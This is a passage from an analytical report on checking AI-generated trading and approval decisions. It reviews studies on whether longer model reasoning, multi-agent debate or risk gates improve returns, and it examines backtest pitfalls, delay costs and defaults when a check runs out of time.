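A fund that wants to know only its approval precision can label a random sample of accepted proposals instead of searching for wrong proposals. If a sample of 300 contains no bad ones, precision is above about 99%. This result applies only to the current proposer and does not measure false rejections.

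Running the verifier twice on each wrong proposal also reveals the correlation ρ. Suppose 30 of 300 wrong proposals pass a single check. If the checks were independent, about 3 would pass twice. If 12 pass twice, ρ is one third, as in the Beta example, and further checks of the same kind will catch fewer errors than independent checks would.

Finding errors that always pass takes many more repetitions. In Han's simulations, it was hardly possible to tell from five verdicts per error whether a tenth of errors always passed or passed 97% of the time, but it was possible from 50. The difference hardly matters for a system that makes three checks, because an error that passes each check 97% of the time gets through all three 91% of the time.

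The labels can be wrong too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) analyzed 37 models' answers to a test of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. On seven of these, all or all but one of the models chose the same wrong answer, at least partly because the test itself was flawed. A fund should have a person recheck cases where several models contradict a label. It shouldn't let another model produce the labels unchecked, because that model may make the same errors the fund is trying to measure.

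This kind of measurement works for facts and rules but not for the merit of a trade, and it is also limited where errors must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs, and can't justify assuming independence to calculate them. A fund with three checks, each with a measured false-approval rate of 1%, therefore can't multiply the rates and claim a combined rate of one in a million. To support that claim directly, it would have to test about three million wrong proposals without any of them passing all three checks.

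## Whether more reasoning improves trading and other decisions

A fund can't count how often its verifier approves bad investment ideas, but it can run the same system with and without extra reasoning and compare the profits. Several research groups have done this with past market data. Most found no reliable gain in returns, but their tests could have detected only very large gains. Effects on risk were easier to detect.

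### One year of trading at different reasoning levels

The most carefully controlled comparison is *The Price of Thought* by Chen and Wang (2026). They had three inexpensive language models (DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) rank 100 widely traded US stocks on each of 241 trading days in 2024. Within each comparison, they changed only the reasoning setting and kept the information, prompt and trading rules the same.

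The model received the stocks in four batches of 25. It gave each stock a score q between −1 and +1 for its expected return over the next five trading days relative to the others, and stated its confidence c in that score. Code then calculated the signal

q × (0.5 + 0.5c),

bought the ten stocks with the highest signals and sold short the ten with the lowest. (A short sale profits when the price falls.) The two sides were equally large, so a general rise or fall in the market had little effect on the result. The simulation held each position for five days and charged 10 basis points for every purchase or sale.

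Chen and Wang repeated this with three kinds of information. The first was numerical data such as past returns, volatility and trading volume, with random codes instead of company names. The second was recent news with the names left in, and the third was the same news with names, dates and other identifying details removed.

For DeepSeek and GPT, the baseline was no reasoning. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off reliably, so its baseline was the "minimal" setting. The table shows the change in daily return, in basis points after trading costs, when the reasoning setting went from the baseline to "low". The last column gives the size a true effect would need for each comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

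| Model and information | Change in daily return | 95% interval | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, numbers | +6.2 | −7.2 to +19.6 | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek, named news | +0.4 | −9.0 to +9.8 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek, masked news | +1.4 | −6.8 to +9.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT, numbers | +3.5 | −2.5 to +9.6 | 8.7 |
| GPT, named news | −0.6 | −5.9 to +4.7 | 7.5 |
| GPT, masked news | 0.0 | −4.3 to +4.4 | 6.2 |
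| Gemini, numbers | +0.8 | −6.2 to +7.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemini, named news | −0.1 | −8.1 to +7.8 | 11.4 |
| Gemini, masked news | −1.1 | −8.4 to +6.2 | 10.4 |

Before looking at the results, Chen and Wang set 0.25 basis points a day as the smallest worthwhile gain. They would consider a gain established only if the whole interval lay above that value. All nine intervals included zero, so none met this standard.

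The amount of extra reasoning varied widely between models. Based on the paper's token totals, GPT at its low setting used about 92 reasoning tokens per batch, or fewer than four per stock, so the three GPT comparisons barely test the effect of reasoning. Gemini used at most about 2,000 tokens per batch, and DeepSeek averaged about 22,000 across its three reasoning levels (low, high and maximum).

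The study also did not test the largest models, use a separate verifier to check the scores before the code chose the portfolio, or require any model to accept or reject a particular trade, all of which matter for approvals. In the example of the car parts maker, the verifier can compare the argument for one order with a press release, so longer reasoning might reveal that the proposer misread the forecast, but there is no such mistake to find when a model ranks 25 anonymous stocks by past returns.

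### Why no detected gain doesn't mean no gain

A worthwhile gain of 0.25 basis points a day is about 0.6% a year. The most precise of the nine comparisons, GPT with masked news, could reliably detect only gains of at least 6.2 basis points a day, or about 16% a year. For DeepSeek with numbers, the smallest reliably detectable gain was about 48% a year. Extra reasoning could have added 5% a year in every case, a valuable gain for a fund, and the study would probably not have detected it.

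The number of trading days needed to detect a true daily gain δ with 80% probability is roughly

n = (2.8 × σ / δ)²,

where σ is the typical daily scatter of the difference between the two portfolios. For GPT with masked news, the standard error in the paper implies a σ of about 34 basis points. Detecting a gain of 0.25 basis points would then take about 148,000 trading days, or nearly 600 years. A gain of 2 basis points a day, about 5% a year, would still take nine.

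The experiment produced 808,800 predictions but far fewer independent observations. The 100 predictions made on one day all depend on that day's market and go into a single portfolio, so they yield only one return. Returns on neighbouring days aren't fully independent either, because the portfolio holds each position for five days. A year of 241 trading days contains only 48 separate five-day periods. Chen and Wang therefore based their intervals on the 241 daily returns and widened them to allow for the overlap.

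They conclude that the baseline setting should be the default, since extra reasoning costs money and may bring no benefit. But the cost was tiny. Low reasoning added 38 cents to GPT's bill for the whole year with numbers and lowered it by 28 cents with named news. For a $10 million fund, a daily gain of 0.25 basis points is worth $250. At these prices, computation costs should hardly affect the choice, and a fund could reasonably use either setting. Delay and less predictable behaviour are better reasons for caution.

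A losing strategy may improve and still lose money. Of the 18 portfolios behind the nine comparisons, 13 had a negative average return after trading costs, and the best earned about 2% a year.

### The same model on the same days

A single run might make reasoning look better or worse by luck, so Chen and Wang compared three runs for every model and kind of information on 48 of the trading days, chosen without regard to their returns.

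GPT with masked news gained 5.8 basis points a day from low reasoning in one run, lost 6.7 in another and lost 2.4 in the third. Gemini's results with both kinds of news also changed sign between runs. A fund that tested either model only once could therefore be misled about the value of reasoning.

Small differences in scores had large effects on the portfolio because the code traded only the highest- and lowest-scoring stocks. Two GPT runs ranked the stocks very similarly, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.95, but shared only about 15 of the 20 selected stocks. More reasoning made Gemini's choice of trades less repeatable, as its runs shared about 13 stocks at the minimal reasoning setting and between 10 and 11 at the low setting.

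One result in this part of the study was clearly negative. With masked news, DeepSeek lost 9.0 basis points a day from low reasoning (interval −16.2 to −1.8), and all three runs lost between 7 and 11. Chen and Wang classify this as harm, and the finding held under two other ways of calculating the interval.

The loss on the 48 selected days is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the three runs was the year-long run restricted to those days, and over the full year reasoning raised that run's return by 1.4 basis points a day. Repeating the run shows that the loss was not an accident of the model's sampling, but not that the days were typical. The 48 days of decisions produced returns on only 68 trading days. This was also one of nine comparisons between low and baseline reasoning. If reasoning had no effect in any of them and they were independent, the chance of at least one result this extreme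 would still be about 12%.

More reasoning wasn't consistently better or worse for DeepSeek, the only model tested at four levels. With named news, maximum reasoning beat high reasoning by 4.6 basis points a day on the selected days, but was still 4.1 basis points below no reasoning. A fund that compared only the two highest settings would have concluded that more reasoning helps.

The direction also depended on the season. For DeepSeek with numbers, low reasoning lost 10.0 basis points a day in the first half of 2024 and gained 20.7 in the second half. Seven of the nine annual results changed sign when Chen and Wang left out one quarter or another. After correction for the number of tests, none of these seasonal differences was statistically significant, so they may be noise as well.

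Reasoning had a clearer effect on whether the models followed the output format. With reasoning, Gemini's unusable answers on named news fell from 54 to 14 out of 964 batches, while GPT's on numbers rose from 4 to 14. Such failures matter in an automated system, and a firm can measure them in an afternoon, but they didn't predict returns.

### Smaller tests and added risk analysis

Sodha (2025), in *When Reasoning Fails*, used a similar design. Both versions of the model received the same instructions, but one scored stocks directly and the other could use up to 512 tokens for hidden reasoning. The study also compared them with two conventional statistical methods, ridge regression and a random forest. According to Chen and Wang, the reasoning version had no advantage after trading costs. They also cite a 2026 test by Sitjar, who switched step-by-step reasoning on and off in a model that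 traded a fund tracking the S&P 500. Reasoning produced no overall improvement in trading results or in how well the model's stated confidence matched its success. Neither test is strong evidence against a small gain, since a single fund produces only about 250 daily returns a year.

Reasoning might make a trading decision worse in several ways. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper published by Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested four models with simple, structured and step-by-step prompts. They found recurring faults in the models' stock recommendations, including misunderstood financial concepts and errors carried over from one step to another. In a longer chain of reasoning, such an error can affect more steps. Chen and Wang suggest that a model might also abandon a useful first judgement, or become more confident without gaining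 any new information. In their system, higher confidence strengthens a stock's signal and can cause the stock to be added to the portfolio. They did not test any of these explanations.

Extra computation can also produce new information instead of a longer argument. In *To Trade or Not to Trade* (Emmanoulopoulos, Olby and colleagues, 2025), language models proposed equations for how a stock's price moves. Code fitted each equation to past prices, simulated possible future prices, and used the simulations to estimate risk figures such as the loss that the stock should rarely exceed. A trading model then decided every day whether to buy, sell or hold, using either a news summary alone or the summary plus the risk figures and some measures of the price trend.

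The comparison covered seven language models and four stocks (Apple, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Ford) from September 2024 to April 2025. The main measure was the *Sharpe ratio*, which divides the average return above that of a safe investment by the volatility of the returns. The ratio averaged 0.88 with news alone and 1.40 with the added figures, a 59% increase. The paper reports 37%, apparently because it divides the gain by the higher value.

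The results behind these averages were mixed. In 6 of the 28 combinations of model and stock, the language model never produced a working equation, and both averages exclude these. Of the remaining 22, 14 improved and 8 got worse. If each result were a coin toss, 14 or more would improve about 14% of the time, and the combinations are less independent than coin tosses because they share four stocks and one seven-month period. Buying and holding each of the four stocks would have given an average Sharpe ratio of 1.39, almost exactly the same as the improved traders.

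One of the 14 improvements is a reason to doubt the Sharpe ratio as a measure. Using only news, Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly traded Ford stock and made $5 on $1,000. When it was also given risk figures, it lost $306, but its Sharpe ratio rose from −2.26 to −1.86. The ratio divides the return above that of a safe investment by volatility. The $5 gain was less than a safe investment would have earned, and dividing that shortfall by very low volatility made the ratio strongly negative. When a strategy earns less than the safe return, taking more risk can therefore raise its Sharpe ratio.

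Emmanoulopoulos and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for language models trained to reason. Their results are a reason to test whether calculated risk figures help a particular system, but don't establish that the figures improve trading in general.

### What debate changed

A debate among several models adds reasoning and checking. Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, tested this using agents with roles such as valuation, risk and technical analysis, much like those in TradingAgents. At the start of a quarter, each agent read a memo with prices, news, company filings and economic data, and divided a portfolio among up to 35 stocks. In the debates, the agents criticised one another's portfolios and revised their own. The simulation held the final portfolio for the quarter and recorded the result. The main experiments used 35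 such scenarios from late 2021 to 2025.

Huang and colleagues also had GPT-5 score the agents' arguments for logic, evidence, attention to alternatives and sound causal claims. Across 210 runs, the average score was almost uncorrelated with the portfolio's Sharpe ratio (0.07) and return (0.03).

This result has its own weaknesses. Nearly all the scores in those runs were close together, with a standard deviation of 0.02 around an average of 0.84, so the correlation is based on small differences between good arguments. The 210 runs also used the same 35 scenarios six times each, and several scenarios came from the same quarter, so there are far fewer than 210 independent observations.

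A separate comparison covered a wider range, with more demanding instructions raising the average reasoning score from 0.72 to 0.84. Without a debate, the average portfolio of three agents earned 4.2% a quarter with basic instructions, 4.6% with instructions that asked for causal arguments, and 4.1% with the most demanding instructions. Huang and colleagues call the improvement from the middle version significant, but their table uses a threshold of p < 0.15 instead of the usual 0.05. The gain of 0.4 percentage points is weak evidence that better reasoning raises returns, since it disappeared when the arguments improved further.

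The clearest change was in risk. The three agents with the most demanding instructions had lower volatility than a single agent with basic instructions (18% versus 22%) and a smaller maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak (8.3% versus 9.8%). But they also kept more of the money in cash (17% versus 8%).

An investor can always reduce risk by holding more cash. Investing only a share w of the money in a portfolio with volatility σ lowers the volatility to wσ and reduces the expected return above the safe rate in the same proportion, so the Sharpe ratio stays the same. Here, the invested share fell from about 92% to 83%, which by itself would reduce volatility from 22% to about 20%. Roughly half the reduction therefore came from cash, and the rest must have come from choosing different stocks or weights. The Sharpe ratio was 1.00 for the single agent and 1.04 for the three agents, a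 difference well within the noise.

Adding a round of debate to the middle set of instructions had a similar effect. Volatility and drawdown fell, partly because the agents again held more cash, but returns and the Sharpe ratio also tended to be lower. In a longer debate with four agents and five rounds, the cash share rose to between 55% and 61%. A fund could reduce risk this way with a simple rule to hold more cash, whereas the longer debates cost about $5 to $8 and took 7 to 13 minutes per scenario.

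Huang and colleagues think the main problem was that agents gave up their own views too readily. In one scenario with a severe market fall, three arrangements of language models ended with the same portfolio. The researchers therefore made agents revise again if their portfolios became too similar after revision, and limited changes from the original portfolios to 10%. With two agents, this raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.14 (p = 0.028). Gentler reminders to disagree had no measurable effect.

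The paper interprets this as evidence that debate helps when it preserves independent views. The rule may instead have worked by keeping the debate from changing the portfolios much, which would fit the lower returns after ordinary debate. When the researchers added a third agent, the improvement shrank to 0.04 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Another intervention, which made agents repair weak causal arguments, improved their reasoning scores, but the Sharpe ratio fell by 0.09, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

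None of these results include trading costs. Even without those costs, the debate portfolios beat an equal split of the money among the available stocks only 33% of the time.

### Trading with and without a risk gate

A risk gate is a set of fixed rules that reduces or blocks positions before they become orders. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, compared the same trading system with and without a risk gate in a test environment called TradeArena. In these runs, simple rules based on price trends and economic signals generated the trades, not a language model, so the comparison measures only the gate's effect.

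In 120 artificial markets, the gate lowered the average return by 4.5 percentage points and reduced the maximum drawdown by 1.5 points. It raised the return in only 22.5% of the markets. It also reduced rejected orders by about 38 per market, apparently because the system without the gate kept trying to place orders that the simulated market wouldn't fill.

Results with real prices for the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ethereum depended heavily on the period.

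| Period | Return with gate | Return without | Maximum drawdown with gate | Maximum drawdown without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2026 | 13.6% | 7.5% | 36.6% | 51.0% |
| 2021–2023 | −15.9% | −35.1% | 36.6% | 51.0% |
| 2022–2024 | 15.1% | 43.9% | 25.3% | 29.3% |
| 2023–2025 | 34.7% | 53.6% | 27.4% | 26.8% |
| 2024–2026 | 2.1% | 39.5% | 19.6% | 15.6% |

The gate greatly improved both return and risk in the window that included the 2022 crash (the first row), but it lowered returns in the other three. In the last two windows, it didn't reduce the drawdown either. The gate worked more like insurance against a crash than a way of recognising bad trades, and it gave up a lot of return in most of these windows.

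Xue also varied the gate's strictness in three artificial markets. Lowering the maximum position from 50% to 20% of the portfolio cut the return from 45.9% to 24.3% and volatility from 10.2% to 6.5%. An investor could have reached the same volatility by putting 64% of the money into the looser version and leaving the rest in cash, which would have returned about 29%, almost five percentage points more than the strict limit. The strict limit may still be worth having because it protects against errors that never occurred in the simulation, such as Citigroup's oversized basket.

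A fund testing debate or position limits should compare its return with what a mix of the original portfolio and cash would have earned at the same level of risk. If the new method doesn't beat that mix, it has made the fund more cautious without improving its decisions.

### How past data can mislead

All the trading studies above are *backtests*, which simulate how a strategy would have performed in the past. A backtest can go wrong in ways that a test on mathematics problems cannot.

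A language model whose training data included articles about the 2024 stock market could recommend a stock because those articles reported that its price rose. Removing names makes this less likely, but Chen and Wang acknowledge that it can't rule it out. Extra reasoning could make the problem worse by giving the model more opportunity to identify the company from a masked description. Most portfolios in their study lost money, so anything the models had memorized evidently didn't help much.

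*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* presents a trading system, BlindTrade, whose agents never see tickers or company names. In the first seven months of 2025 it achieved a Sharpe ratio of 1.40 ± 0.22. The ±0.22 describes how much the result varied between 20 versions of the system with different random starting points. All 20 traded in the same seven months, so it doesn't include the uncertainty about whether those months were typical. If daily returns are independent, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio measured over T years is about

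1 / √T,

which is 1.3 for seven months. With that uncertainty included, the result is still compatible with a system that has no skill.

The choice of stocks can also bias a backtest. If a researcher tests a strategy only on companies that are still successful today, the test leaves out those that went bankrupt. Of the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues examined, 48 were reported to have some protection against this bias, and 50 were reported to keep development and test data in chronological order.

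Trying many versions and reporting only the best one can also make chance look like skill. If a researcher tests 20 strategies with no skill over one year, and their results are independent, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 on average. With 100 strategies, it will be about 2.5. When Chen and Wang varied the number of stocks in the portfolio, 1 of 36 combinations met their standard for a worthwhile gain from reasoning, and chance alone would produce nearly one. They reported all 36, and the gain disappeared once they corrected for the number of tests.

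A fund can avoid remembered prices and selective reporting by running both settings on live data without placing orders, which Chen and Wang recommend before any real use. It can't avoid the wait. Suppose the fund has its approving model judge 250 proposals a year, once with short and once with long reasoning, and the verdicts differ on 10% of them. Only those 25 trades reveal anything about which setting is better. If single results scatter by 200 basis points, as in the earlier example, the average of 25 has a standard error of

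200 / √25 = 40 basis points,

four times the 10 basis points that an average trade earns. After a year, the fund would know how often reasoning changes a decision, but not whether it changes decisions for the better.

### Decisions with a known answer

*Reasoning or Overthinking* (Vamvourellis and Mehta, 2025) tested three OpenAI models on classifying the tone of 4,845 sentences from financial news. Between five and eight people with financial knowledge had labelled each sentence as positive, neutral or negative, so every case had a reference answer. The models were asked for the label alone, for reasoning followed by the label, or for the label followed by an explanation. The table gives the results for sentences on which all the people agreed, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives the three labels equal weight.

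| Model | Label only | Long reasoning, then label | Label, then explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.895 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.890 | 0.799 | 0.830 |
| o3-mini | 0.797 | 0.784 | 0.825 |

Reasoning before the answer lowered the score for all three models. Vamvourellis and Mehta suggest that the models overthink a task that people do by intuition. The last column casts some doubt on this. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 don't produce hidden reasoning before they answer, so an explanation that comes after the label can't have influenced it. Yet asking for that explanation lowered GPT-4o's score as much as asking for reasoning first, and lowered GPT-4.1's about two thirds as much. The wording of the prompt evidently caused some of the drop. Chen and Wang avoided this problem by changing only the reasoning setting.

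The labels record how people read a sentence, not how the stock price reacted, so a high score doesn't mean a model would trade profitably. The labels are also less certain than the table suggests. On sentences where only 50% to 65% of the labelers agreed, every combination of model and prompt scored between 0.48 and 0.56. All three models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently to the same prompts.

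None of these studies includes loans, insurance claims or treatment decisions, so they don't show whether longer reasoning would help there. Where an expert can establish the right decision from the file, a test would at least be much easier than in trading. Suppose an insurer has a model decide the same past claims with and without extra reasoning. If reasoning corrects a share b of the decisions and spoils a share c, the number of claims needed to detect the difference with 80% probability is roughly

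n = 7.8 × (b + c) / (b − c)².

With b = 4% and c = 2%, this is about 1,200 claims. The insurer could take them from its archive without waiting for any outcome. It should count wrongly paid and wrongly refused claims separately, because reasoning might reduce one kind of error and increase the other. A lender could use the same kind of test to check whether a model reads payslips and bank statements correctly. Predicting whether the borrower will repay is more like judging the merit of a trade.

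## Time limits and the choice of cases to examine longer

In most of the backtests above, longer reasoning used more tokens but did not delay the simulated trades. Chen and Wang, for example, left delay out of their simulation. This probably did little harm, because the news they used stopped at 9:00 a.m. and their trades took place when the market opened half an hour later. A fund that reacts to a press release in the middle of the day has no such pause, and the price may move while its verifier runs.

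### How long a decision can wait

*Latency* is the time between receiving information and acting on it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of 15 trading systems built on language models, lists typical latencies for several styles of trading. It also includes a timing test of TradingAgents with the smallest supported model and the shortest reasoning. The median time over five runs was more than 240 seconds, and larger models and longer reasoning would presumably take longer.

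Several other studies timed models on narrower tasks. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) measured how long Anthropic's Claude models took to accept or reject a laboratory sample. *FORCE-Bench* (2026) timed GPT 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on financial research. *Fine-Tuning an Order-Flow Foundation Model for Sub-Second Forecasting* (2026) describes a model that reads market orders instead of language.

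| Decision | Typical time | Measured systems of similar speed |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency order | Under 0.0001 s | None of these models |
| Other algorithmic order | Under 0.1 s | Order-flow model, 0.01 s |
| Order within the day | About 1 s | Haiku 5.5 without reasoning, 0.9 s |
| Card payment | One or two seconds | Haiku 5.5 without reasoning, 0.9 s |
| Ordinary order, held for days | About 10 s | Opus 5.5 (7.8 s) and Fable 5.1 (10.2 s) on hard cases |
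| Negotiated block trade | Minutes to hours | Research on a company's performance, 91–109 s; TradingAgents, over 240 s |
| Credit decision | Seconds to weeks | Any of these |

The figures in the rows for cards, block trades and credit are rough and general, not measurements. US lenders generally have 30 days to tell an applicant the result of a complete application, although many online lenders answer at once. The ten seconds for an ordinary order is a typical time, not a limit, and a fund that plans to hold the car parts maker for a month can often wait longer.

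No language model is fast enough to check a high-frequency order, so fixed rules must do it. A model could still help set the limits beforehand. A card payment leaves time for a short answer at best, because the card issuer shares the one or two seconds available with the shop's bank and the card network. The median answer time is 0.9 seconds, so half the answers take longer.

The model times for ordinary orders are also optimistic, because the laboratory prompts included all the data needed for each decision, whereas a verifier may first have to find and read a filing. In *FORCE-Bench*, the slowest tenth of the company research questions took around three minutes or more with every model, and a 60-second limit sharply lowered the scores.

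Some papers use "high-frequency" loosely. *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps its system's justifications short to stay "within HFT latency limits", but tests the system on prices at four-hour intervals.

Faster hardware might allow models to be used in more decisions. *Exstill* (2026) presents a chip design that, by its developers' figures, would complete a turn of reasoning in 57 milliseconds. But speed alone wouldn't make such decisions profitable. The order-flow model's forecasts arrived in time, yet none of the price moves it predicted within a second was large enough to cover a trading cost of about 2 basis points.

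### What a second of delay may cost

Suppose 5% of a fund's orders are bad and lose 50 basis points each, while the good ones earn 5. A check stops 60% of the bad orders and wrongly stops 2% of the good ones. Per order, it saves

0.05 × 0.60 × 50 − 0.95 × 0.02 × 5 ≈ 1.4 basis points.

If each second of waiting costs 0.05 basis points, the check is worthwhile as long as it takes less than 1.4/0.05 = 28 seconds. If a second costs 10 basis points, the limit is 0.14 seconds. The error rates are the same in both cases, so a firm can't decide whether to use a verifier based on its accuracy alone.

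A slower check is worth using only if its additional savings exceed the cost of the additional delay. If it stops 80% of bad orders instead of 60%, with no more false rejections, it saves another 0.5 basis points. That offsets the cost of ten more seconds of delay in the slow market and a twentieth of a second in the fast one.

Waiting costs the fund money because other traders act on the same information and move the price to where the fund expected it to go. Random price moves during the wait cancel out on average. If the fund starts with an advantage of 5 basis points, a delay cost of 0.05 basis points per second means the advantage halves in about 69 seconds. At 10 basis points per second, it halves in a third of a second.

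A fund can estimate this cost from its own records by measuring how far prices moved in the expected direction in the seconds after each past signal. For a share with a yearly volatility of 30%, the typical random move is about 1.2 basis points in one second and 3.9 in ten. The fund therefore needs (2 × 3.9/0.5)² ≈ 240 independent signals to distinguish a drift of 0.5 basis points over ten seconds from zero at two standard errors. That is far fewer than the 1,600 trades it would need to find out whether its approvals make money.

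In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), language-model traders performed systematically worse when their actions were delayed, which is some evidence that delay matters even to them. In the fastest markets, however, the cost of delay doesn't rise steadily with each second. Traders may race to react to the same event, and the loser may lose the whole opportunity, after which a further second's delay costs nothing more. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, found that market events cluster at the time a message takes to reach an exchange and return, which is consistent with such races. A fund that can't win them should look for trades that it has time to examine.

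### Two simulators that charge for delay

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents HFTBench, a trading simulation in which slower models get worse prices. It replays second-by-second market data and prompts the models for a decision only when the gap between buying and selling prices exceeds a threshold. All the models receive the same information. The simulated exchange ranks them by response time, and the advantage from trading falls linearly as response time increases.

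Kang and colleagues also developed a method, FPX, for making a model faster by storing its numbers less precisely. Computers multiply 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, usually with little loss of quality. With 4-bit numbers they are faster still, but the model's answers often become much worse. FPX therefore uses 4 bits only in the layers (stages of the model's calculation) that tolerate it best. It runs each layer on sample text at both precisions and calculates the relative error

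ε = ‖16-bit output − 4-bit output‖ / ‖16-bit output‖,

where the double bars measure the size of a list of numbers. It then converts a chosen share of the layers, those with the smallest errors, to 4 bits and leaves the rest at 8. Each conversion saves about the same amount of time, so the share of converted layers controls the speed.

The table shows the results for the largest model tested, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters.

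| Precision | Response time | Daily return |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits throughout | 1,302 ms | 17.2% |
| 8 bits throughout | 801 ms | 23.1% |
| 20% of layers at 4 bits, the rest at 8 | 713 ms | 26.5% |
| 40% of layers at 4 bits, the rest at 8 | 623 ms | 12.9% |
| 60% or more at 4 bits | 558 ms or less | 0% |

A smaller model with 7 billion parameters lost 12.9% at 8-bit precision, where it answered in 394 milliseconds, and 3.3% at 16-bit precision, where it took 619 milliseconds. Kang and colleagues conclude that a fast response doesn't help if the decision is poor, and can even speed up the losses.

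These returns come from two stocks, Nvidia and Amazon, on one day, 5 August 2024, when share prices fell sharply around the world. The threshold was a price gap of 2%, which is extremely wide for such heavily traded stocks. Kang and colleagues tried different proportions of 4-bit layers and reported the best result, so the 26.5% partly reflects selection. The smaller model's results also suggest that the returns are noisy. With FPX it was only 8 milliseconds faster than at 8 bits, and less precise, yet it lost 7.3% instead of 12.9%.

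The simulation's penalty for delay is also an assumption, and even the best model was thousands of times slower than real high-frequency traders. HFTBench is good evidence that the best setting can lie between the fastest and the most accurate, but a fund can't use the benchmark's results to find its own best setting.

Cheng, Granger and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Not Algorithms*, varied reasoning effort and market speed in a real-time simulator. Agents built on frontier models chose which tenders to accept and then carried out the trades. In such simulations, a tender is usually an offer to buy or sell a large block of shares at a fixed price. Whoever accepts it then has to close the position at changing market prices.

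More reasoning improved decisions but delayed them. The agent became competitive when Cheng and colleagues used it only to judge the tenders. This division makes sense because judging a tender is one decision with several things to weigh, while trading out of the position takes many small decisions with little time for each. The small fund could divide the work in the same way, with its model judging the 5,000-share purchase and the broker's software splitting the order. The result comes from a simulator, though, and real tenders may allow more or less time for reasoning.

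### Running checks at the same time

A fund can shorten the wait by running checks at the same time. Suppose one model takes four seconds to compare the forecast with the press release, and another takes six seconds to judge the trade. Running them together takes six seconds instead of ten. At a delay cost of 0.05 basis points per second, the four seconds saved are worth 0.2 basis points, or $4 on the fund's $200,000 order.

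Running the factual check and the trade judgment at the same time is faster, but the fund also pays to judge orders that the check stops. If the check stops 5% of orders and judging a trade costs 10 cents, the fund wastes an average of half a cent per order. Fixed-rule checks can still run before both models.

Parallel checks take as long as the slowest one. If each of five independent checks finishes within three seconds 95% of the time, all five do so only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. When every check must accept, the system can cancel the remaining checks after a single rejection, but it must wait for the last result before approving, so most of the delay falls on good orders.

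Debates are harder to speed up this way because each reply depends on the one before. Ten of the 15 systems in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* add delay through communication between agents, on top of the models' own response times.

### Approvals that go stale

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) distinguishes environments that stay the same while a model reasons from those that change. Coding is usually the first kind and trading the second, so a trade approval applies to the market as it was when the verifier received its data.

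For the share with 30% yearly volatility, the typical price move after t seconds is about 1.2 × √t basis points. In the four minutes that TradingAgents needs, this comes to 19 basis points, nearly twice the 10 that the fund hopes to earn. A human verifier can take much longer. The trading agent AllPath waited a median of 8.8 hours for its operator, more than a full trading session.

For an order with a price limit, price rises and falls during a delay don't offset each other. The fund's verifier approved buying the parts maker at no more than $40. If good news lifts the price to $40.50 while the model is still reasoning, no one will sell at the limit. If the company announces a recall and the price drops to $38, the order goes through immediately. A stale approval is therefore most likely to result in a trade when the news is bad.

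The fund's own account can change as well. Suppose the fund considers two separate orders for the parts maker, each worth 2% of its assets, and the cap is 3%. If the verifier examines them at the same time, both pass because neither has been executed yet, even though together they exceed the cap.

A system can restart its examination whenever something relevant changes. *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) points out that older trading algorithms were written as if the market stood still while they calculated, so in a fast market they might have to restart before they ever finish.

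If relevant changes happen at random, once every τ seconds on average, the chance that nothing changes during a check of t seconds is

e^(−t/τ).

With an average of one change a minute, a ten-second check has an 85% chance of finishing before the next change, and a four-minute check has a 1.8% chance. The fund would have to start the four-minute check about 55 times on average to complete it once.

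The fund can avoid this by checking facts that change slowly separately from those that change fast. A slow model can check once whether the press release gives a forecast for this year or for 2028, because the answer will be the same in four minutes. Code can then check the price, the available cash and the total position again just before the order leaves. The approval might state that it is valid for five minutes, for a price between $39.60 and $40, and only if the company has published nothing new. If any condition fails, the code holds the order back.

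A recheck at the start of the model's reasoning isn't enough. *OpenFinGym* (2026), a test environment for trading agents, reads the current price and order book before the agent acts, but fills orders at the latest market prices. An agent that reasons for a long time in between may therefore trade at a different price from the one it was given.

### What happens when time runs out

Any system with a deadline also needs a default, the action it takes if no verdict arrives in time. The default should be approval if the share of good proposals among the late cases is above the break-even precision λ/(1 + λ), and rejection otherwise. At a cost ratio λ of 20, the break-even precision is about 95%, so a fund should reject late proposals by default if only 80% of them are good. A card issuer may reasonably approve small payments by default, since nearly all of them are genuine. Card networks can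 answer on behalf of an issuer that doesn't respond, under rules agreed in advance.

When a check runs out of time, the best default may be different for orders that reduce risk. If the fund is trying to sell a falling position, automatic rejection leaves it with the risk it wanted to remove. The default should also suit the cases that run late, which are often harder than average.

Barazandeh and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 accept or reject 1,200 simulated laboratory samples, for which a program could calculate the best decision exactly. Accepting a good sample earned 1 unit and accepting a bad one lost 1, apart from a tiny deduction for processing. If the answer was late, the system rejected the sample.

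With reasoning switched on, 45% of Haiku's answers arrived before the 2.1-second deadline. These were worth 0.05 units more than rejection on average, and the late ones would have been worth 0.25. Haiku could decide how long to reason, and the deadline mainly removed the answers for which it had reasoned. Of the answers that arrived in time, 96% contained no reasoning.

Someone who measured quality and speed separately would have multiplied the average value of all answers by the share that arrived in time, and predicted 0.1605 × 0.4525 = 0.073 units per decision. The system delivered only 0.023. The overestimate is

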